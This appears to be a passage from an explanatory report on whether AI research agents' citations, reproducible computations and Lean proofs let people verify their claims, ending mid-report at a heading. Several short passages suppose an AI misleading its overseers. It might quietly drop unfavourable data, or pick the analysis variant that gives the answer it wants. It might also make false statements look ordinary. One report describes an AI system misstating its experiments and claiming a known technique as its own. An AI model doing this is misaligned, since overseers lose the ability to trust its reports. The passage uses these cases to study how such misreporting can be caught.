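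For all 11 models, more than 94 per cent of the links worked and more than 80 per cent of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported between 39 and 77 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. Someone who only clicked on GPT-5.4's links would have found nothing wrong, although the pages supported fewer than half of its claims. The three openly available models in the study often failed to produce a report with citations.

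The sources that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 cited supported their claims less often than those cited by the older Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this. Developers have since released more models, to which these percentages may not apply. The percentages are also less precise than they look. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but some of their success rates, such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent, are possible with 30 questions and impossible with 130. If each model answered only about 30, small differences between models could be due to chance.

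Suppose the public body investigating an AI developer received a report with 400 claims, supported at the same rate as GPT-5.4's. About 209 of them would lack support from their cited sources. If officials checked only that the links worked, they would accept those claims along with the rest. Checking every claim against its source would keep officials from being misled, but the report would still waste much of their time because they would have to reject the unsupported claims or research them again.

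### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits, for two of the models. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6 to 16.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, an average fall of 42 percentage points. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline occurred by 10 calls. All scores for links and topics stayed above 92 per cent.

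Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model that has read many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. A model that searches more may also write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The researchers also don't report how many citations each percentage is based on.

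If the pattern is general, it is a problem for anchoring, because people save the most time when they delegate very large searches to an AI. But the study covered only searches of the open web, and an AI searching one fixed collection of records might do better or worse.

### How much do the AI judges get wrong?

These support rates depend on the AI judge. For the topic test, Onweller and colleagues cut each source to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention cutting sources for the support test, but in their outline of the procedure, both tests use the same fetched page. If the support judge also received only the opening of a long document, it would have rejected claims whose evidence came later.

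They calibrated the support judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they do not report how often the reviewers agreed with it. That matters because a judge's errors don't simply cancel out. Let s be the true share of supported claims, a the chance that the judge accepts a supported claim, and b the chance that it accepts an unsupported one. Then

measured share = a × s + b × (1 − s)

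GPT-5.4's measured share of supported claims was 47.7 per cent. A strict judge that accepted 80 per cent of supported claims and 5 per cent of unsupported ones would give that result if the true share were 57 per cent. A lenient judge that accepted 95 per cent of supported claims and 20 per cent of unsupported ones would give it if the true share were 37 per cent. These error rates are invented, but they suggest that a fairly good judge could be off by about ten points in either direction. An error of that size would still leave the share of supported claims far below the share of working links, which was 100 per cent.

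Other audits do report how closely their AI judges agreed with people. Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students classify 50 sentences into six categories, and their AI judge chose the same category 76 per cent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between two students working independently was 0.71, and agreement between the judge and the students' final verdicts was 0.62.

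*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared its judge with people on 100 checks of whether a cited source supported a claim, and found a correlation of 0.62. If the judge and the people each accepted half of the citations, they would have agreed on about 81 of the 100.

### Two ways to score the same answer

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited nine publicly available search and research products in August 2025, using 168 questions about contested public issues and 135 from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology. An AI judge compared the statements in each answer with every source listed, whether or not the statement cited it. The researchers could therefore distinguish statements that cited the wrong source from statements that none of the listed sources supported.

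In one worked example, an answer contains seven statements, six of them relevant to the question, and seven citations. Only four of the citations point to a source that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 57 per cent. Five of the six relevant statements, or 83 per cent, have support somewhere in the listed sources. A reader could confirm those five by searching every source, but following only the citations would often lead to a page that does not support the statement.

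OpenAI's GPT-5 did best among the deep research agents. Its citations were accurate 79.1 per cent of the time, and 12.5 per cent of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. YouChat's citations were accurate 72.3 per cent of the time, but 74.6 per cent of its relevant statements had no support. An agent that cites sources for only a few statements can have fairly accurate citations and still leave most of its answer without evidence.

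Some of the other figures deserve caution. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3 per cent in the table of results but 40.3 per cent in the text. For Perplexity, 58.0 per cent of citations were accurate, yet 97.5 per cent of relevant statements were unsupported. The reported averages imply three or four accurate citations per answer. For both percentages to be right, nearly all of those citations would have had to support statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

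### Where the support gets lost

Hirsch and colleagues investigated where errors enter a report. A deep research system usually consists of several AI agents. Some search and summarise pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" combines the notes into the report. Facts and citations can change each time one agent passes material to another.

To locate an error, Hirsch and colleagues compare what an agent wrote with the material it received. An AI judge first looks for passages in this material that support the sentence. If there are none, or they support only part of the sentence, the agent made something up. If the passages support the sentence but have no citations of their own, the agent relied on material nobody could trace. If they do have citations, the judge checks whether the agent dropped some or all of them. When a sentence passes these checks, the method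 repeats them on the agent that supplied the passages.

They used 20 questions to apply this to three open-source systems that led a public ranking in May 2026. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them, compared with 28.5 per cent in MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent in TrajectoryKit.

The kinds of error differed as much as the totals. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, 95 per cent of the errors in the final reports were inventions, typically precise statistics credited to sources that do not contain them. In AI-Q, only about 31 per cent were inventions. In its other errors, the agents had material for the sentence but had lost the citation, cited too few sources or relied on an uncited note. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers could not open.

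So unsupported claims are often not false. Evidence for the PwC percentage existed, for example, but the agent didn't pass on its source. For somebody checking the report, the result is nearly the same, because they have to find the evidence again.

Agents made the fewest mistakes when they worked on one document at a time. In AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of the extracts from single pages had errors, compared with 70.8 per cent of sentences in the notes that combined several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the extracts instead of the notes. On 50 questions, the share of sentences with a supporting citation rose from 64.5 to 69.7 per cent. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well. The gains are modest and, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points, could be due to chance. But if errors arise mainly when an AI combines sources, people have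 a reason to ask for the exact passage behind each claim as well as a link.

### What journalists found

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised an audit for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In it, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. DW (2025) reported that journalists assessed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

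DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a summary by one of the broadcasters, reports that 31 per cent of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major inaccuracies affected 20 per cent, and 45 per cent had at least one significant problem. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers. The EBU (2025) attributed this largely to poor sourcing.

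A smaller BBC study eight months earlier had found significant problems in more than half of the answers. The EBU sees some improvement since then but warns against comparing the two sets of results directly. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) describes a Polish replication with similar results. The EBU still relied on its 2025 figures when it called for AI companies to be accountable for accuracy, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

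Using human judges avoids the problem of AI grading AI, but these judges work for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. Hiding the assistants' names stops the judges from favouring one assistant over another, but they could still be prejudiced against AI answers in general.

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, ran a smaller test. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the most important news in Quebec, with a link to an article for each story. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that he received 839 links, of which 311 led to an actual article. Only 142 of those articles, or 17 per cent of all the links, matched the chatbot's summary. Roy judged the matches alone, and he counted plagiarised summaries as failures.

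### When the source is wrong

The automated audits check only whether a cited source supports the AI's statement, so a citation can receive the top score when the AI accurately repeats a false statement from a web page. The EBU's journalists could catch some of these errors because they compared the answers with their own knowledge and professional sources.

Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) covers one case of unreliable sourcing. An answer can reproduce propaganda word for word and link to the right page, and a reader who checks the link will still find that the page supports the answer.

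Scientific papers carry the same risk. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) notes that investigations into fake papers at Hindawi, an imprint of the publisher Wiley, had led to more than 11,300 retractions by 2024. A report could quote any of those papers correctly and still be relying on retracted work.

Primary documents are the preferred sources for anchoring a conclusion. A company's filing settles whether the company told investors something, but readers need other evidence that what it said is true, because the filing is only the company's word. Similarly, a model's logs are good evidence of what it wrote to a user but much weaker evidence of why it wrote it.

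### Why published rates differ so widely

Three of the audits above used questions from the same public collection, DeepResearch Bench, for at least part of their tests. Rao and colleagues tested only whether links worked. The other two groups tested whether sources supported the claims. Onweller and colleagues found support rates of 39 to 77 per cent for leading models, and Hirsch and colleagues found 7 to 59 per cent for three open-source systems. According to Rao and colleagues, the collection's designers had reported citation accuracy of 78 to 94 per cent. The groups tested different systems and also counted different things.

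Suppose a paragraph has five factual sentences and one link at the end, to a page that supports only the last sentence. Different studies would assess it differently. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues would score its accuracy at 100 per cent, because they count citations and its only citation supports the sentence it follows. Onweller and colleagues would score its support at 20 per cent, because they apply a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Rao and colleagues would record a working link and no fault. A journalist who judged the answer as a whole might fail it for poor sourcing.

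Problems look more common when counted per answer than per citation. If each answer has five citations, and each citation has a 7 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, independently of the others, about 30 per cent of answers will contain at least one bad citation. The EBU's 31 per cent is therefore compatible with a much lower error rate per citation.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of measure, even within one study. Before Hirsch and colleagues changed AI-Q, 87.6 per cent of its citations were good, but only 64.5 per cent of the sentences that needed a supporting citation had one. A developer could truthfully advertise the first figure, even though the second would matter more to a reader trying to confirm the whole report.

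The highest published rates of invented references come mostly from models that wrote them from memory, without a search tool. Rao and colleagues mention a study in which 13 such models invented between 14 and 95 per cent of their references. In their own test of three models with search, the share of dead links differed by subject. It was 5.4 per cent in answers about business and 11.4 per cent in answers about theology.

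Researchers also treat inaccessible pages differently. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not open about 15 per cent of sources and left them out of their support calculations, whereas Onweller and colleagues counted blocked pages as failed links. No single percentage describes "AI citation accuracy", and a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and out of what total.

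### The Auditable Autonomous Research standard

Rasheed and colleagues propose a set of common measures called the Auditable Autonomous Research standard. They consider a research agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers may use only the agent's output, the cited sources and a structured record of how the two connect. If they have to repeat the experiments or piece together the reasoning from activity logs, the agent does not count as auditable.

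That comparison is too demanding if taken literally, because an agent can generate a report in minutes and few human checks are much quicker. An example from Rasheed and colleagues suggests that it is more sensible to compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the research by hand. The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers, reported that it had made training AI models more efficient, although its method used 23 per cent more computation. Evaluators needed hours to trace the mistake through code and logs, nearly as long as it would have taken them to do the research themselves.

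The structured record is a network of sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link has a label showing whether one item supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for the other, and each "supports" link also has a strength between 0 and 1. Reviewers can follow the links from a claim back to its sources. Four measures then describe the report.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source ÷ all claims |
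| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Contradictions between sources that the agent reports ÷ all contradictions between the sources it retrieved |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

The sentence about PwC would score well on coverage because a path links it to a press release, but its citation would fail on soundness. Rasheed and colleagues give a longer example with four sources and three claims about whether looking up documents makes AI answers more accurate. In the version with hidden reasoning, coverage is 0.33 and soundness is 0.25. Transparency is 0 because the agent mentions neither of the two contradictions. A version with the links spelled out scores 1 on all three measures. The example illustrates the formulas but isn't evidence that a real agent can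 achieve those scores.

To score soundness, somebody must decide whether a source supports a claim and how strong the support must be. If an AI judge makes those decisions, its errors affect the score. Contradiction transparency covers only the sources that the agent retrieved, so a one-sided report could still get a perfect score if the agent never opened the opposing study.

Audit effort is the most relevant measure for anchoring because it is the time people spend checking claims. Rasheed and colleagues report no measurements of it. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about 10 minutes per sentence, and at that rate one person would need about 67 hours to check 400 claims. But the annotators were classifying errors against an agent's working material, which is a different task from comparing a claim with a cited page.

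Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources on the path behind each claim, as an easier substitute for timing experts while they check it. A claim that rests on one 300-page filing would look easy to verify by this measure, since its path has a single source. If the agent also gave the page and sentence, the count would stay the same, but the expert could finish in a minute instead of an afternoon.

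## Are computations and formal proofs better anchors than documents?

People who check a citation have to judge whether a passage supports a claim. With a computation or a formal proof, a machine does part of that work. Running a script shows whether it prints the reported number, and a proof-checking program shows whether a proof is valid under its rules. Careless reading is less likely to affect the results of these tests, but they establish something narrower than the conclusion people usually want.

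### What rerunning an analysis establishes

Suppose the AI reports to the public body that, after a recent update, the developer's model failed to admit 23 per cent of its mistakes to users. It attaches the data and script behind the figure. An official runs the script on a computer that the AI doesn't control and gets 23 per cent. The official then knows that the script produces this figure from these data, so the AI didn't invent it or get the arithmetic wrong.

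The official still doesn't know whether the data are right. If the AI assembled the dataset and dropped the worst conversations, rerunning the script will reproduce the same flattering figure. The official would have to compare the dataset with the original logs to find the omission, so the computation's reliability still depends on primary documents.

The method may also be wrong for the question. The script might count a mistake as admitted whenever the model's next reply contains the word "mistake", even if the reply blames the user. Rerunning the script wouldn't reveal this error, but reading its code might.

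Even if the data are accurate and the method is sensible, the answer can depend on which cases the analyst leaves out. The invented figures below show how many mistakes the model failed to admit before and after the update. Each conversation contains one mistake.

| Type of conversation | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Test by the developer's staff | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
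| Ended after one reply | 30 of 50 | 15 of 50 |

An analyst could reasonably exclude the staff tests, because staff wrote those questions to provoke mistakes. The share of unadmitted mistakes then falls from 50 in 150 (33 per cent) before the update to 35 in 150 (23 per cent) after it, so the update seems to have made the model more honest. Another analyst could keep the tests and exclude conversations that ended after one reply, because the model had no later chance to correct itself. The share then rises from 25 in 150 (17 per cent) to 35 in 150 (23 per cent), so the model seems to have become less honest. If an analyst excludes both groups, the share is 20 per cent before and after the update.

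An analyst can publish a script that anyone can rerun to get the same result. But an AI biased toward a particular answer could try every version of the analysis and present one that produces it, without falsifying anything. Ten yes-or-no choices in the analysis allow 1,024 versions.

One advantage of computations over documents here is that officials can change the line of code that excludes the staff tests and see how the result changes. They could also decide on the exclusions before anyone sees the results, or run all the reasonable versions and see how much the results vary, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. But someone other than the AI has to decide which versions are reasonable, and that person needs to know the subject.

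### AI-written research with the code attached

Evaluators have found similar gaps in research by AI systems. Rasheed and colleagues discuss an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist, the system that reported an efficiency gain despite using more computation. Five of its 12 proposed experiments failed to run because of coding errors, which rerunning the code would reveal immediately.

Other faults occurred even though the code ran. In one project, the system's plan was to test a method with several values of a setting called k. After later revisions, the code effectively tested only one value, but the paper still described the broader test. Rerunning the code would have reproduced the published result, so a reader would have had to compare the code with the text to find the problem. The system also presented micro-batching, a standard technique for training AI models, as its own discovery.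 Rerunning the code could not have exposed that error, because it concerned other people's earlier work.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer agents could do the whole job. They gave AI agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both.

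Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may favour their own approach. Still, AI systems had already saturated CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can rerun published analyses, so working code is now only a weak sign that the research is good. The people who noticed the difference in this experiment were experts who already had their own answer, and someone who asks an AI an open question usually has no such expert to consult.

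### How a formal proof works

Mathematical proofs in ordinary prose are also hard to check, because they leave out steps the writer considers obvious and the reader has to fill them in. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten in the organisers' own trial, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI also attempted the problems with an internal model and believed at least six of its solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon pointed out possible holes in at least one of those. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that the correctness of such proofs "is hard to establish without expert review".

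A formal proof replaces the expert's reading with a mechanical check. The most widely discussed tool for this is Lean, a proof assistant, or program that checks mathematics written in a precise computer language. A simple example, used in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean: `theorem (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1`, with a name after the first word. The first bracket introduces a real number x, the second assumes that x is at least −1, and the part after the last colon is the conclusion.
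2. A person or an AI writes a proof. Here it can use the fact that the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square cannot be negative, the assumption makes x + 1 at least zero, and the product of two such numbers is at least zero.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, including the algebra that a mathematician would skip.
4. A small part of Lean called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

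Nobody has to follow the proof, because the kernel, an ordinary program with fixed rules, checks it the same way whether it has five steps or five million. The check works even if the AI that wrote the proof intends to deceive, so people have to trust the kernel instead of the AI. The kernel is short enough for specialists to inspect, and anyone who doubts it can run the proof through a second kernel that other programmers wrote.

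A Lean proof is thus a certificate in the complexity-theory sense, but it can certify far more than network colourings, including universal claims about infinitely many numbers. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues present formal proof as a remedy for the unreliability of language models in mathematics, and they test this approach on open problems on a large scale.

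### What a person still has to read

The kernel confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. If somebody changed −1 to 1 in the example, Lean would accept a proof of a weaker theorem that doesn't cover numbers between −1 and 1. If somebody added the assumption that x is below −1, the two assumptions would contradict each other and Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion, including 0 = 1.

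Such mistakes can be subtle. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different. A statement may also depend on many pages of definitions, and an error in any of them can change the theorem. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), users noted that an AI paper had proved a formal version of a Mathematical Olympiad problem that was weaker than the real one. One user had at first taken such papers to mean that AI had solved the actual Olympiad problems.

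A person must also look for gaps and added assumptions. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, which leaves that step unproven. Authors can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and could prove any theorem easily by declaring its conclusion as an axiom. Both are easy to detect because Lean flags any "sorry" and can list every axiom behind a proof. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in August 2026, the files listed a "sorry" count of zero, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026).

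Checking what the statement means takes more work, but usually far less than checking the proof would. It also helps if the AI didn't write the statement. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris describes Formal Conjectures, an open collection of unsolved problems already written in formal language, which Google DeepMind launched in May 2025. An AI that proves one of these problems could not have worded the statement to suit its proof, though the people who wrote it may have made mistakes.

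Even an accurate formal statement may cover less than the headline suggests. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids and carries a $1 million prize. According to the proof, a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth within a finite time. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) specifies that the result covers only fluids acted on by an outside force. The prize problem includes this version, but a reader who sees only that AI has "solved Navier–Stokes" may assume that the proof also covers fluids with no outside force.

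Most of the public body's questions have no formal statement to prove. One exception might be whether the developer's logging software records every change to the model. A formal proof that it does would make the absence of a log entry much better evidence that no change took place. Officials would still have to establish that the developer's servers ran the software the proof covers.

### A proof of the theorem but not of the paper

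OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result as a paper in ordinary mathematical language, together with a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper, because the two contain different arguments.

They illustrate this with the theorem about x³ − x² − x + 1. They gave an OpenAI model a bad proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the supposed factorisation equals −1. Instead of translating the error, the model found the right factorisation and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the original argument was wrong.

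An AI that translates written proofs into Lean typically revises its code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel does not compare the code with the original proof, so it will also accept code that repairs an error or replaces the whole argument. If the original proof is wrong, the AI has to depart from it to produce code that the kernel accepts.

Bastounis and colleagues found that a lemma, or intermediate result, in the Navier–Stokes paper is stronger than the corresponding Lean theorem. The lemma limits the size of one function by using the derivatives of another. Four extra derivatives are enough in the paper's version, but the Lean version requires five. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code give different limits for a term involving pressure and reach them by different methods.

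None of this shows that the theorem is false, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

How much the mismatch matters depends on what people want to rely on. Someone who needs only the theorem can ignore the paper if the formal statement is right. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma has no formal proof of it and must check the paper by hand. Using AI to translate the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid this, because somebody would then have to check the translation.

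Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can be relied on to translate every text faithfully. A careful person can still compare one short statement with its formal version, and that comparison matters most for anchoring.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of results in fields from algebra to theoretical computer science. OpenAI calls them raw research data rather than polished papers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, so people who want to check the rest have to read the prose.

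A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a single sign error, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. A kernel would reject a faulty step in a formal proof, but it would not detect a missing citation or a statement that differs from the intended one.

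The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the total, but they reflect only the errors people found almost immediately, so the true rate could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

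Confirming the results has taken longer than refuting them. Mediafax reports in *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians said its participation did not validate the results. Infobae's account from late November gives the number of withdrawals but not how many manuscripts independent mathematicians have confirmed.

One reason is that some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?* that a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he looked at were better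 at citing other authors, and Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the release as the start of a new era.

A formal proof would let people accept an unreadable paper's main theorem without understanding the argument, but they would still need to read the claim closely. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes this as a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which puts the real part of all the relevant zeros at exactly 1/2. A Lean proof of the manuscript's claim would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

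Proofs also establish little about the AI that produced them. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. This selection doesn't weaken the proofs, but it keeps readers from working out how often the model succeeds, and Sutherland has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

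The proof may also be unavailable. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof. Until then, outsiders cannot check the proof and must rely on OpenAI's claim.

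### Correct answers to Erdős problems

A proof can be valid and its statement accurate, but people may still learn little from it because the result was easy or already known. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions in his papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which listed 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, 685 of them as "open".

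That month, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts. A month later, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke described the work accurately in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 had located published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten others, which saves mathematicians from repeating that work.

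Volunteers have since kept a public register of AI work on the problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted its entries through June 2026.

| Who did the work | Similar published work | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with little human help | None found | 61 |
| AI, with little human help | Found afterwards | 25 |
| AI, with little human help | Known beforehand | 38 |
| People and AI together | Varies | 132 |
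| AI-assisted literature search | Object of the search | 84 |

Comparable published work existed for 63 (51 per cent) of the 124 entries in which AI worked with little human help. The register covers many kinds of activity, so an entry isn't necessarily a complete solution. *From Solvers to Research* also mentions a separate study that classed 13 problems as addressed. AI produced apparently new solutions to five of them and found existing solutions to the other eight.

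There is no similar count of trivial solutions, partly because people disagree about what is trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which selects the most interesting of the remaining problems as a test for AI, says that many of the solved problems were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. It names three exceptions, problems 90, 146 and 183.

Problem 90 is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this number grows only slightly faster than n, and offered $500 for a proof or disproof. On 16 April 2026, Bloom put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to rebut the idea that Erdős problems were all trivial. An AI disproved the conjecture about a month later. Bloom writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he was very surprised,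 though less so when he learned that the disproof was a counterexample generalising Erdős's own construction.

The first AI proof for Erdős Problem 728, on the divisibility of factorials, settled a version of the problem that Erdős may not have intended. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that members of the website's forum worked out which version he probably meant, and that in January 2026 a user asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to cover it. The extended proof became the first recognised solution of an Erdős problem by AI alone.

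A forum member with a record of finding earlier solutions then searched the literature and found none for this problem. The write-up says that an earlier solution may still exist, since no search can rule it out. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but it can't confirm that AI solved the problem first, because that depends on everything mathematicians have ever published.

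## Do people check the evidence, and do they catch the errors?

Anchoring a conclusion in evidence protects people only if someone checks the evidence and notices when it doesn't support the conclusion. Most people who use AI say they check its answers at least sometimes, but few open the links. Those who do examine the evidence catch many errors but miss others. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer from an AI "over-reliance". How often it happens depends partly on what people see beside the answer.

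### What people say they do

In May 2025, researchers from Google and the Ad Council, a US non-profit that runs public-information campaigns, surveyed 1,503 adults chosen to resemble the US population. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of them thought AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked, in an open question, whether, why and how people check AI results. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 669 (75 per cent) said they checked at least sometimes, and 117 (13 per cent) said they always did. The 75 per cent doesn't describe the whole sample, more than a third of whom reported no use of AI.

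Many respondents said they checked because they had seen AI make mistakes, or because an error could embarrass them at work. About a quarter compared the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine. Those who didn't check often said the task was unimportant or that they trusted the AI. One person said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some had checked at first and stopped once the answers seemed reliable.

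Another 11 per cent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew. This approach saves time and catches absurd answers, but Kelley and colleagues warn that people who follow it may skip checking when errors are hard to spot. It would be particularly weak against a misaligned AI, which would have a strong incentive to make its false statements look ordinary.

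In a second survey from the same month, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. An even higher share, almost 95 per cent, said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 said they never did and only 14 said they always did. The two surveys probably differ on "always" because the researchers asked about checking in different ways. Kelley and colleagues let people describe their habits in their own words, whereas Warren, Eser and colleagues listed seven steps, such as reading the AI's sources or asking an expert, and asked how often people took each one.

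Neither survey measures how many answers people check. Someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say they check "sometimes", and people may overstate a habit they think they ought to have.

### How often people open the sources

Records of behaviour show much less checking. Google often places an AI Overview, a summary written by AI, above its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing data from a panel of people and found that they clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. When there was no AI Overview, people clicked on a search result in 15 per cent of visits. People were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing an AI Overview.

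The 1 per cent figure is somewhat too low, because it counts clicks on only the first three links in each summary. It also includes trivial searches, such as for a shop's opening hours, where few people would bother to check the answer.

People in studies of chatbots look at sources more often, but still not very often. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over references or clicked on them less than 25 per cent of the time with every chatbot. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with participants hovering over them about 22 per cent of the time and clicking on them about 12 per cent of the time. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, even when the chatbot's references were less accurate.

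In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put ten questions of their own to a chatbot. The researchers counted moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, as a check. By that generous definition, participants checked just under 10 per cent of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976), and more than half of the participants never checked any.

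### When the evidence is on the same screen

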